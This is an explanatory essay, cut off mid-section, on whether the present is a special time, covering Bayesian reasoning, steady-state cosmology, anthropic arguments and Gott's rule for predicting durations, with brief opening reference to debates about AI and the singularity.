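# The Copernican principle applied to time: whether the present is a special moment, and what that means for forecasting

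## What does it mean to say that the present is not special?

The Copernican principle is the assumption that our position as observers of the universe is not special. Astronomers developed it for position in space. Applied to time, it means that the present moment is not special either. People have used that idea to estimate how long a Broadway show will run and how soon humanity will die out, and to dismiss the idea that our century could be a turning point.

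The principle is most familiar today from arguments about artificial intelligence. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech he gave to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told his readers that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", meaning a period of technological change so fast that the past is little guide to what follows. A month earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) gave the usual reply to the darker forms of this claim, which is that people have made such claims before. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought that nothing could prevent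 a nuclear third world war.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, turned this reply into a general rule that commentators, especially those who write about AI, should start by assuming that they do not live in a particularly important period. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts the habit of looking for precedents because he thinks they console us and lead us to underestimate how new our situation may be. Old predictions cannot settle this disagreement. Mueller's list shows that confident people have been wrong about catastrophe, but people living before any real turning point could have drawn up a similar list. Whether the Copernican principle can settle it depends on what the principle means, which is less clear than its name suggests.

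*Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) reads the Copernican principle in space as the claim that the laws of nature single out no observer, point or region. This is more plausible than the claim that all places are alike, since we live on a planet and most of the universe is nearly empty. In *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, the philosopher of physics James Weatherall (2025) distinguishes several ideas that share the principle's name. Hardly anything follows from merely denying that the Earth occupies a privileged spot. Cosmologists instead assume that our surroundings are representative in some definite respect. For instance, distant stars have spectra like the Sun's, so astronomers infer that similar nuclear reactions power them. Weatherall regards this as a working method, which cosmologists adopt because they could hardly study the universe at large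 without it and can revise when observations conflict with it.

"Not special", then, is an unfinished phrase. One has to add what the present is supposed to be representative of, and in what respect.

### Three claims under one name

Writers on time have finished the phrase in three ways:

- The uniformity claim: on the largest scale, the universe looks much the same at all times.
- The random-moment claim: when we come upon a thing, we see it at a random moment of its life.
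- The ordinary-period claim: our own period is not unusually important in human history.

The uniformity claim belongs to physics, and it is weak. According to the physicist Daniel Holz, we live at a privileged time in cosmic history, when the density of dark energy (whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up) is just starting to dominate. Even if this refutes uniformity outright, the ordinary-period claim survives, because all of human history fits inside this cosmic epoch, so living in it doesn't make one century more special than another. The random-moment claim also survives, because a tourist who walks past a theatre on an arbitrary day catches the play at an arbitrary point in its run, regardless of the cosmic epoch.

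The random-moment claim comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he writes that if your location is not special, you are observing a thing "at some random point in its period of observability". From this he derives a rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. He would not use the rule at a wedding, where the guests see the marriage on its first day because the couple invited them to. The random-moment claim is false for these guests, but that tells them nothing about the cosmos or the importance of their century. An acquaintance who meets the same couple years later, for reasons unconnected with the marriage, may meet the condition that Gott's reasoning requires. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how the observer came to encounter the thing.

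DeBoer separates the ordinary-period claim from cosmology, writing that he is interested in "human terms and a human timeline". The claim can be false even if the others are true. Suppose the universe never changes on the large scale, but the inhabitants of one planet come within an hour of destroying themselves in one particular year, and never again. That year matters more than the years around it, but the universe is still uniform, and a tourist who sees a play on that planet that year still sees it at a random point in its run.

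Proving or refuting one of the claims would provide little evidence about the others. For example, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold built the uniformity claim into a cosmological theory in 1948. Even if they had been right, human history would still have had its wars and inventions, because their principle concerned large-scale averages and allowed for local variation.

People do confuse these claims. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Milan Ćirković and Amedeo Balbi (2019) argue that nobody can say whether we live in a typical cosmic epoch. They count this against Gott, who left the failure of Bondi and Gold's principle out of his list of Copernican successes. The criticism of his evidence is fair, because successes in space lend little support to a claim about time. But the random-moment claim requires only that the date of our visit be unrelated to the stage the thing has reached,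 and a visit to the theatre can meet that condition in any kind of universe. Ćirković and Balbi are more careful about the ordinary-period claim, stressing that to undermine typicality in time is not to endorse "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own times are paramount.

The random-moment claim supports the ordinary-period claim in one case, when it is applied to human history as a whole. If we see that history at a random moment, we are unlikely to be in its most important century, because there are many centuries. This can make the ordinary-period claim probable but doesn't guarantee it, since somebody has to live in the most important century. DeBoer concedes that a special time is possible, but asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone believes in one. How extraordinary that evidence has to be is a question about probability.

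### Evidence and the two urns

Gott explains the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random and draw one ball from it at random. The ball is number 7. Which urn do you have?

Before the draw, each urn had a probability of one half. This is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before one takes the evidence into account. Next comes the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A draw from the small urn produces ball 7 with probability 1/10, and a draw from the large urn produces it with probability 1/1,000. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, here 100: the evidence is a hundred times more probable if you hold the small urn than if you hold the large one. The *posterior* is the probability after one takes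 the evidence into account, and Bayes's theorem gives it most simply in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the small urn, a probability of about 99%.

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Daniel Whitmire (2025) uses similar urns and describes ball 7 as a typical draw from an urn of ten but a highly atypical one from an urn of a million. Typicality is a good aid to intuition, but the calculation does not need it, because it only compares how well two hypotheses predict the same ball. Balls 3 and 10 would have given the same factor of 100. Ball 11 would have ruled out the small urn, because its likelihood there is zero.

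A Bayes factor of 100 in favor of the small urn is not always enough to make it the more likely one. If you know that your urn came from a warehouse with a thousand large urns for every small one, the prior odds on the small urn are 1 to 1,000. Drawing ball 7 raises them to 1 to 10, so the probability that the urn is large is still about 91%. Two people who start with different prior odds can agree on how strong the evidence is, calculate correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions.

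The example becomes an argument about time if we replace the balls with moments, or with people, and treat the present, or oneself, as the ball that was drawn. (Philosophers call the version with people the self-sampling assumption.) Everyone agrees on which balls you might have drawn from the urns, but it is much less obvious which moments you might have found yourself in, or which people you might have been. The set from which you treat yourself or the present as a random draw is called the *reference class*. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) gives some of the candidates: all observers who could exist, all who exist now, only the intelligent ones, or some narrower group. Different choices can lead to substantially different conclusions.

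The same problem arises with moments in time. A year with electric light is very rare among the 250,000 or so years of our species but ordinary among the last hundred. Ćirković and Balbi therefore accept calling a time typical only with a qualifier, such as "typical within the lifetime of the Sun".

### Equal chances of what?

Equal priors were justified for the urns because you picked one at random. There is no such procedure for history, so people tend to fall back on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to favour one over another. DeBoer's argument relies on this principle when he treats every stretch of human existence as equally likely to be the important one.

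The trouble with indifference is that the same knowledge can lead to different answers, depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and you know nothing else about it. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre is 1/2. But a side under half a metre means a volume under one eighth of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

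The prior probability that the most important event of the human past happened within the last hundred years depends on whether we count years, people or inventions. If we count years, it is 100 out of 250,000, or 0.04%. If we count people, it is far higher, since about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, a figure that deBoer himself gives. If we count inventions, it is higher still, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in his reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. The first two figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which is as large as the effect of ball 7.

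One solution is to choose the unit according to what causes the event. The rate of asteroid strikes doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so for asteroid strikes one should count years. Larger populations produce more playwrights, so for the greatest playwright one should count people. For nuclear weapons or a technological revolution, Alexander would count technological and economic advances. This seems right, but it is no longer indifference, because one needs to know something about what causes the event. People often disagree about exactly that. For example, someone who expects AI to change little will not accept recent inventions as the right unit.

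The philosopher Yann Benétreau-Dupin, whom Ćirković and Balbi quote with approval, prefers to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Here that set would run from 0.04% to well above 7%. This range fairly describes our ignorance, and it gives very little support to the claim that the importance of our time is absurdly improbable.

### Improbable and suspicious

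A prior of 0.04% doesn't necessarily make a claim hard to believe. If a friend draws a ball from the large urn, out of your sight, and reports number 643, you believe the report at once, even though the chance of drawing that ball was one in a thousand. But if ball 1,000 wins a prize and your friend reports number 1,000, you would want to see the ball, even though the chance of drawing it was the same. The second report is suspicious because there is an obvious explanation for why your friend might make it even if it were false.

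Good evidence quickly overcomes a low prior probability. Alexander puts the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles at 0.05%, or odds of about 1 to 2,000. If the Hollywood sign is a million times more likely to be visible from a maternity ward there than from one elsewhere, seeing it raises those odds to 500 to 1 in favour.

Those who doubt that our time is important usually find the claim suspicious as well as improbable. In a later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer blames a natural human tendency to assume that we live in the most important time because we are in it. If he is right, people will announce a turning point about as readily in ordinary centuries as in extraordinary ones, so the announcement has a Bayes factor close to 1 and should barely change our beliefs. The same applies to any other evidence that would look the same in an ordinary century. But a measurement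 that would come out differently if nothing unusual were happening keeps its full weight as evidence, however eager people may be to report it.

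## Has the assumption held up in cosmology?

Astronomers can test the uniformity claim directly, because light takes time to reach us. We see a galaxy whose light has travelled for five billion years as it was five billion years ago, so surveying distant galaxies also means surveying the past. If the universe looks much the same at all times, distant galaxies should resemble nearby ones.

### A universe without a history

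Einstein's first model of the universe, from 1917, fully satisfied the claim. Its matter neither drifted apart nor came together and, as Weatherall explains, each moment was the same as every other. About a decade later, astronomers found that distant galaxies are moving away from us, which ruled the model out. The models that replaced it kept the assumption that the universe is alike everywhere in space but dropped the assumption that it is alike at every time. Galaxies that are moving apart used to be closer together, so the universe was denser in the past.

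Bondi and Gold (1948), in *The Steady-State Theory of the Expanding Universe*, wanted to restore the assumption about time for methodological reasons. Following the physicist Ernst Mach, they held that distant matter affects the outcome of local experiments, so the laws of physics might be different in a denser universe, where nobody has ever done an experiment. If the universe is changing, the light of distant galaxies set out when it was denser, and astronomers must guess which laws held then to interpret that light. They could rely on laboratory physics only if the universe had always been the same. Bondi and Gold therefore postulated that the universe, on the large scale, is alike at all places and all times, and called this the perfect cosmological principle. The ordinary cosmological principle covers only places. They did not insist that their principle was true, but they thought that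 without it "cosmology is no longer a science".

The principle led them to a theory. A universe that had stood still forever would have reached thermal equilibrium long ago, with everything at one temperature, and ours hasn't. A contracting universe would contain even more radiation relative to matter, so the universe must be expanding. Expansion alone would thin matter out over time, violating the principle, so new matter has to appear throughout space to keep the density constant. The biographical entry *Bondi, Hermann* credits this idea to Gold. The rate is at most one proton mass per litre every billion years, far too slow to notice. New galaxies form as the old ones move apart, so every large region contains the same mixture of young and old galaxies at all times.

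That last consequence exposed the theory to refutation, and the trouble came from radio astronomy. Suppose that equally powerful radio sources fill space evenly. A source at twice the distance appears a quarter as bright, and a sphere of twice the radius holds eight times as many sources. So whenever astronomers lower their brightness limit by a factor of four, their count should rise by a factor of eight:

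number of sources brighter than S ∝ S^(−1.5)

In an expanding universe the light of distant sources weakens further, so under the steady-state theory the count should rise a little more slowly than this. The observed count rose faster. A 1955 Cambridge survey gave an exponent near 3, inflated by errors in the data. *Radio luminosity function and the number flux-density relationship for the discrete sources*, which corrected for clustering and other distortions, still gave 1.8, or about twelve times as many sources for each fourfold drop in brightness. This excess of faint sources meant that powerful sources had been more common in the past. Ryle and Clarke (1961), in *An examination of the Steady State Model*, presented the case against the theory to the Royal Astronomical Society in February 1961. According to the *Fred Hoyle* exhibition of St John's College, Cambridge, Martin Ryle told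 a press conference that month that he had proof. Quasars, the brilliant compact objects that astronomers began to identify two years later, also turned out to lie mostly at great distances.

Decisive evidence against the steady-state theory came in 1965. In *A measurement of excess antenna temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories reported that their antenna picked up about 3.5 degrees more noise than they could account for, equally from every direction and in every season. According to NASA's *Cosmic Times*, Robert Dicke's team at Princeton was building an instrument to look for such a signal at the time. In a companion letter, *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation* (1965), Dicke's team interpreted the noise as heat left over from a hot, dense early universe. Supporters of the steady-state theory suggested that it was light from ancient stars, scattered by dust.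 But many separate dust clouds could hardly produce such uniform radiation, with a spectrum so close to that of a body at a single temperature, and most cosmologists abandoned the theory.

So the uniformity claim is false. The fear that motivated it was also unfounded, since cosmology remained a science without the perfect cosmological principle. Cosmologists still assume that the laws they discover on Earth hold in other places and times, which Weatherall calls Aristotle's principle. They have used that assumption to reconstruct the history of a universe whose contents have changed enormously.

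### When observers can exist

Dicke had already asked what such a history implies for the people who observe it. In *Dirac's Cosmology and Mach's Principle*, a 1961 letter to *Nature*, he took up a coincidence that the physicist Paul Dirac had noticed in the 1930s. The electrical attraction between an electron and a proton is some 10^39 times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, in units of the time light takes to cross an electron, is a number of very roughly the same size. Since the universe keeps getting older, the two numbers can match only for a while, unless gravity weakens at the right rate. Dirac did not believe that we happen to live just when they match, so he concluded that gravity is weakening.

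Dirac's inference relies on the temporal Copernican principle, and Dicke showed where the inference goes wrong. Living things need carbon and other elements that only stars produce, so at least one generation of stars has to burn out before anybody can measure the age of the universe. Living things also need a star for warmth, so nobody will measure it after all the stars have burnt out. How long a star lasts depends on how weak gravity is compared with the electrical force, and in Dirac's units a typical lifetime is near his large number. Anyone who lives while ordinary stars are shining will therefore notice the coincidence, even if gravity never changes. Precise tracking of the Moon's orbit has since found no weakening of gravity as large as Dirac expected.

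Brandon Carter, the physicist who later devised the doomsday argument about humanity's future, generalised this in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974). He argued that our position in the universe is necessarily privileged to the extent required for observers to exist, and called this the weak anthropic principle. Carter accepted that we should not assume, without a reason, that we are at the centre of things, but he objected to stretching this into a dogma that our situation cannot be privileged in any way. He cited the perfect cosmological principle as the extreme case.

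Dicke and Carter showed that the present can't be treated as a random draw from all of cosmic time. At most, it can be treated as a random draw from the times when observers exist. Those times may extend trillions of years into the future, because small stars burn their fuel slowly enough to shine that long. The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, which raises the question of why we exist so early.

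### Ten trillion years of starlight

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, worked out how the chance of finding life varies with the date. For any time t, they added up the contributions of stars of every mass m and every earlier birth date:

chance of life at time t ∝ sum of (stars of mass m born at that date) × (chance of an Earth-sized planet at the right distance for liquid water) × (chance of life on such a planet) × (1 if the star is still shining at t, 0 if it is not)

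Loeb and colleagues knew little about the two chances in the middle, so they assumed that both were the same for all stars and all times. Both then cancel out when dates are compared, leaving only the number of stars shining at each date. The answer depends almost entirely on how long stars last. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in all. By the formulas they used, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass lasts about a trillion years, and the smallest stars, with 8% of its mass, last about 10 trillion. Small stars are also far more common than stars like the Sun.

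If only stars of about the Sun's mass can support life, the present is the most likely time for it. If stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass can, the most likely time moves about a hundred times further into the future. If all stars can, life is most likely some ten trillion years from now, around stars of about a tenth of the Sun's mass, and the chance of living as early as we do is at most 0.1%. Our date would look even earlier if life takes a long time to start or if populations grow as a planet ages.

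The calculation also explains why we live at the privileged time that Holz described, when dark energy is just starting to dominate. Habitable planets around Sun-like stars are most numerous at about that time, so anyone who lives near such a star should expect to see it. Loeb and colleagues point out that we still have to explain why we orbit a star like the Sun now rather than a smaller one later.

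*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that the puzzle is worse than this, because a count of shining stars ignores how evolution works. The paper uses a model that Carter introduced in 1983, in which life has to pass through a series of hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than the planet lasts. The chance of completing n such steps in order within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. The same mathematics applies to cancer, since a cell typically has to acquire six or seven rare mutations before it turns malignant.

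The model also gives a rough estimate of n. On planets where evolution completes all the hard steps in time, the average time between steps and the average time left after the last one are both T/(n+1), however hard each step is. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate. With six steps, humanity is among roughly the earliest 11% of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the earliest 1% if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years.

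Both results depend heavily on the assumed future supply of habitable planets. In another model, from *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), humanity comes only slightly earlier than the average civilisation, unless some civilisations spread and keep later ones from arising.

### Barren stars, a deadline or luck

Hanson and colleagues build their explanation on that exception. They suppose that a few civilisations become "grabby", meaning that they expand rapidly in all directions, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations from developing there. If so, no independent civilisation will arise during most of those trillions of years of starlight, because grabby civilisations will already control the planets. Anyone who sees an apparently empty universe must arise before then, and our date is unremarkable among such observers.

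They fit the model with three numbers: the number of hard steps, the speed of expansion, and the rate at which grabby civilisations arise. They infer the speed from our seeing no such civilisations in the sky. If the frontier moves nearly as fast as light, the light that would reveal it arrives only shortly before the frontier itself, so few observers see it before it reaches them. To estimate the rate, they treat our own date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. The model then implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

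These figures follow from assuming that our date is typical. The model has one adjustable rate, fitted to one human date, so it could hardly fail to make us ordinary. Its advantage is that a deadline applies to any kind of life on any kind of planet. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out a difficulty with the model. If most regions of the universe are full, ours is unrepresentative, contrary to the cosmological principle, and we need Carter's weak anthropic principle to explain why we live in an empty one.

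A less exotic possibility is that small stars are poor hosts for life. Young ones give off flares and ultraviolet light that can strip a planet of its atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would solve the puzzle only if it ruled out small stars almost completely. They see little reason to rule them out unless advanced life can arise only by a path close to Earth's. Many planets, for instance, seem to be covered by oceans, where most of the usual hazards would matter much less.

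In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), the astronomer David Kipping asked how probable each explanation makes two facts together: we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and our star is like the Sun, although three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, the smallest kind. He simulated the history of a million stars, allowing three billion years for observers to develop around each. His figures imply the following comparison.

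| Explanation | How many times worse it fits than barren small stars |
|---|---|
| Stars below some mass produce no observers | 1 |
| Planets can produce observers only for a limited time | about 33 |
| A universal deadline stops new observers from arising | about 70 |
| Luck | about 1,600 |

The deadline does badly because it explains when we live without explaining why we orbit a star larger than most. Most of the stars shining before any deadline are small too, so if small stars were good hosts, we should still expect to orbit one. The deadline still fits more than twenty times better than luck. Kipping's version is a simple cut-off date rather than the full grabby model, but adding hard steps would not obviously solve this problem, because small stars need trillions of years to benefit from their long lives and no star has yet had more than 13.8 billion.

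A factor of 1,600 is large enough to answer the objection that somebody has to be early. As with ball 1,000 in the last section, a rare event becomes suspicious when another hypothesis would make it likely. But the factor depends on treating ourselves as a random draw from all observers who will ever live, including those trillions of years from now. Kipping concedes that a prior belief that a universe with more observers is more probable could outweigh his result, though he considers such a prior dogmatic. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* concludes more mildly that life around small stars may be uncommon but could still lie largely in the far future.

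The best explanation at present seems to be that small stars are barren, mainly because it accounts for both facts and astronomers can test it with telescopes. Kipping cites James Webb Space Telescope observations suggesting that the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 may have no atmosphere, while the data on a cooler planet further out remain inconclusive. Signs of life on a planet of another red dwarf, such as the Sun's nearest neighbour Proxima Centauri, would count heavily against this explanation. The remaining possibilities would then be a deadline, luck or something nobody has thought of.

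### Why a typical time is harder to define than a typical place

All these percentages assume that a typical time can be well defined. Ćirković and Balbi argue that it never can be, although a typical place can. As astronomers survey larger volumes of space, averages such as the density of galaxies settle down to the same value in every direction, so we can compare our surroundings with that value. Averages over time don't settle down, because the universe keeps changing in one direction. We also cannot observe the future, and if it is endless there may be no average to compare ourselves with.

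How unusual the present looks depends on how one measures time, even when the beginning and end of the period are fixed. *The Cosmic Coincidence as a Temporal Selection Effect* gives the chance that an observer would find the densities of matter and dark energy as close together as they are now. Between the birth of the first stars and the death of the last, the chance is 0.0008% if every year counts equally, but 6% if every tenfold increase in the age of the universe counts equally. If the period extends to the final heat death of the universe, the chances fall to about 10^−188% and 0.2%, respectively.

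For asteroid strikes and playwrights, the solution was to count whatever causes the event. In principle, the same approach works here if we count whatever produces observers. Loeb and colleagues in effect count the years for which habitable planets exist, while Hanson and colleagues give long-lived planets far more weight because of the hard steps. They disagree about how early we are because nobody knows how often, or by what route, life produces observers. Biological research could narrow that gap, so "never" seems too strong for the period in which stars shine, though it is easier to defend for an endless future.

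In a narrower context, of the kind that Ćirković and Balbi allow, the present can look late rather than early. It falls in the first 0.1% of the era of starlight, but about four fifths of the way from when Earth first became habitable to when complex life will no longer be able to survive on it.

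## Can a thing's age tell us how long it will last?

The astronomers in the last section began with an estimate of how long a period would last and asked how early in it we live. Gott's rule instead uses a thing's age and the random-moment claim to give a range for how much longer it will last.

### The Berlin Wall

Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday. The wall was then eight years old, and he wondered how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West. But the timing of his holiday had nothing to do with when the wall went up or would come down, so he treated his visit as coming at a random moment in the wall's existence.

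Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. A visitor who arrives at a random moment has a 50% chance of arriving during the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of its life has passed, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters have passed, so its future is a third as long as its past. Gott therefore told a friend that there was a 50% chance the wall would last more than two years and eight months but less than 24 years after his visit. It came down in November 1989, twenty years later, so he had visited when about 29% of its life was over, just inside the middle half.

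One correct prediction made with 50% confidence proves little, because a coin flip would be right as often. Gott later applied the same reasoning, with wider limits, to the Soviet Union as of his visit in 1977. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, by the journalist James Glanz (2000), reports that Gott took the country to be 55 years old, which gave it between 17 months and 2,145 years more. It lasted another 14 years, which was within that range.

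### From a random moment to a range

Gott published the general argument in *Nature* on 27 May 1993, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He replaced the 50% of the Berlin prediction with 95%, a more usual standard in science. Let t_p be the time a thing has already lasted, t_f the time it has left, and r the fraction of its total duration that has passed:

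r = t_p / (t_p + t_f)

If we observe the thing at a random moment, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore lies between 1/40 and 39/40, the middle 95% of that interval, with a probability of 95%. When r is 1/40, one part of the thing's life has passed and 39 remain, so t_f is 39 times t_p. When r is 39/40, 39 parts have passed and one remains, so t_f is t_p divided by 39. This gives Gott's rule:

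t_p/39 < t_f < 39 × t_p, with probability 95%

Nothing depends on the choice of 95%. A thing will last at least Y times its present age longer if r is no more than 1/(1+Y), and the chance of that is

P(t_f ≥ Y × t_p) = 1/(1+Y)

If the present is not a special moment in a thing's life, the thing has an even chance of at least doubling its present age. It has one chance in ten of reaching ten times that age and one in forty of reaching forty times. These chances fall so slowly that the average future duration is infinite.

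Gott's rule also implies that the older a thing is, the less likely it is to end soon. Its *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that it ends now given that it has lasted this long, equals one divided by its age. An eight-year-old wall has one chance in nine of falling within a year, while a 99-year-old wall has one chance in a hundred.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland think this part of the argument matches common sense. They imagine a visitor to a geyser park who has no idea how long geysers spout. Stopwatches show that one geyser has been spouting for ten minutes and another for ten years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped while they were watching, but would be astonished if the second did.

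Monton and Kierland also check that the rule gives consistent answers as time passes. The ten-minute-old geyser has a 1/2 chance of reaching twenty minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching forty. If it reaches twenty, its chance of reaching forty becomes 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2. Someone who arrived at twenty minutes and applied the rule would get the same answer.

### Humanity and its spaceships

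Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old. The rule then gives our species a 95% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. If the species is about 300,000 years old, as in Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the limits become 7,700 and 11.7 million years.

Gott finds the first pair of limits sobering because they are similar to the lifespans of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, Neanderthals 300,000, and the average mammal species about 2 million. If we were a mammal species picked at random, and mammal species faced a constant risk of extinction, we would have between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left. The two upper limits are nearly the same, although one calculation uses only our age and the other only the lifespans of other species. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the top of a 95% range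 under Gott's rule is 1,521 times the bottom, so the range overlaps with most reasonable estimates. The two lower limits also differ by a factor of ten.

Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so the rule predicted that it would last between 10 months and 1,248 years more. Gott worries that spaceflight, which is much younger than our species, could easily end long before humanity does. If nobody has settled another planet by then, people will be stuck on Earth with all the dangers that normally kill off mammal species. By 2006 spaceflight was 45 years old, so the rule gave it an even chance of ending within another 45 years.

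Gott concluded that we should plant a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time. He estimated that a colony of eight people would need about 500 tons of supplies and equipment on the Martian surface. If NASA launched as much in the next 45 years as in the previous 45, and sent it all to Mars, it could deliver more than 2,100 tons. The rule provides only the deadline. Whether a colony would protect humanity, and whether eight people could keep one going, are questions about biology and engineering.

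### Plays, politicians and a baseball team

Gott has tested the rule repeatedly. On the day his paper came out, he looked up all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*. He telephoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and then waited for the shows to close.

By 1999, according to an article by the science writer Timothy Ferris (1999), *How to Predict Everything*, 36 had closed, all within the 95% limits. By 2007 the number was 40, again without a miss, and the other four had already outlived their lower limits. An article quoted in the forum thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017) puts the number at 42 by 2016. Gott gives figures for these six shows:

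| Show | Days open by 27 May 1993 | Range for the remaining run | Actual remaining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 4 hours to 273 days | 10 days |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 15 hours to 936 days | 765 days |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 6 to 8,814 days | 234 days |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 757 | 19 to 29,523 days | 101 days |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 20 to 30,303 days | 2,803 days |
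| *Cats* | 3,885 | 100 to 151,515 days | 2,663 days |

The upper limit for *Cats* is more than 400 years, so the range was too wide to be much use to its producers. But a 95% range should fail about one time in twenty, and that can be checked. With 44 independent predictions, we would expect about two failures, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in ten. The shows are therefore consistent with the rule, though there are too few predictions to measure its failure rate very precisely. Four of the six shows in the table ran for at least as long again, compared with the three expected under the rule, but Gott picked these six as notable examples.

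The world's political leaders make a larger sample. On the same day in 1993, 313 heads of state and government were in power in independent countries. Gott reports that by July 2003 the rule's predictions had proved correct for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided, assuming that nobody still in office would stay there past the age of 100. The success rate was 94.55%, and the 17 failures were close to the 16 or so expected among 312 predictions.

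In both tests, Gott took everything that was running on the day his paper was published, a date set for reasons unrelated to the tests. If he had picked new shows or elderly dictators, he would have been choosing the stage at which he saw them, and the moment would not have been random.

The political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle had already studied 2,256 leaders for their book *Of Time and Power* (1991). They found that how long a leader had been in power predicted how long that leader would stay better than any other variable they examined. Gott cites this result in support of his argument. It is more direct evidence than his own count that older things have longer futures, because it compares long-serving leaders with newer ones. But it does not show that the chances follow the formula 1/(1+Y).

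Single predictions are harder to learn from because the limits are so wide. In September 1993 three mathematicians at the University of Southampton, Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please, applied the rule to Britain's Conservative government. The party had held power for 14 years, so they predicted it would stay in power for at least another 4.3 months but less than another 546 years. It lost power 3.6 years later, in May 1997, which was within those limits, but any other result would have been very surprising.

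In the summer of 1996 Glanz, a Chicago White Sox supporter, asked Gott when the team would next win baseball's World Series, which it had last won in 1917. Gott gave a 95% probability that the team would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if it still existed then. It won in 2005. The physicist Carlton Caves points out in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that the same rule gave only about a 10% chance of a victory that early. Giving each of the 30 major-league clubs an equal chance every year would have put the figure at 26%.

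### When Gott would use something else

Gott agrees that people should use better information when they have it. He compares his rule to a telescope that can only locate an X-ray source to within a large patch of sky. If a sharper instrument later finds the source in a small part of that patch, the first measurement was still correct.

Bill Clinton's presidency shows how much data on similar cases can narrow a forecast. On 27 May 1993 Clinton had been president for 127 days, so Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days. Forty earlier presidents had served longer than 127 days, and each makes up 2.5% of that group. At the same stage, James Garfield, the shortest-serving of the forty, had 72 days left, and Franklin Roosevelt, the longest-serving, had 4,295. Gott narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days by also using the constitutional limit of two terms and the historical frequencies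 of death, resignation and re-election. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

All three ranges were right, but the last would have been the most useful to anyone planning around the presidency. Gott recommends his rule mainly for things like the human race, where no such records exist. We know of no other intelligent species whose lifespan we could look up.

Gott also excludes cases in which the observer's moment is not random, such as the wedding in the first section. The universe is another such case, because observers appear only long after the Big Bang. He also would not apply the rule to a radioactive atom whose decay rate he knew, because such an atom is just as likely to decay in the next minute whatever its age.

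Monton and Kierland add that being at a special moment doesn't always stop you from using a thing's age to predict how long it will last. Suppose a ranger hurries you over to a geyser because it is about to spout purple water, which it does exactly once before it stops erupting for good. If you don't know whether purple water tends to come early or late in a geyser's life, you can learn as much from the geyser's age as you could on any other visit. Wedding guests can't use the marriage's age this way because they know they are at its start.

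### The traveller and the tram

Gott derives a probability for the future without stating a prior. In the two-urn example, the answer depended on how common each urn was to begin with, so one would expect the prior to matter here too. After a critic raised this point in *Nature*, Gott gave a Bayesian version of his argument with an explicit prior.

He explains it with a puzzle from *Theory of Probability* by Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics. Jeffreys got the puzzle from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. A man changing trains in a foreign country walks into a town he has only just heard of. The first thing he sees is a tram numbered 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have?

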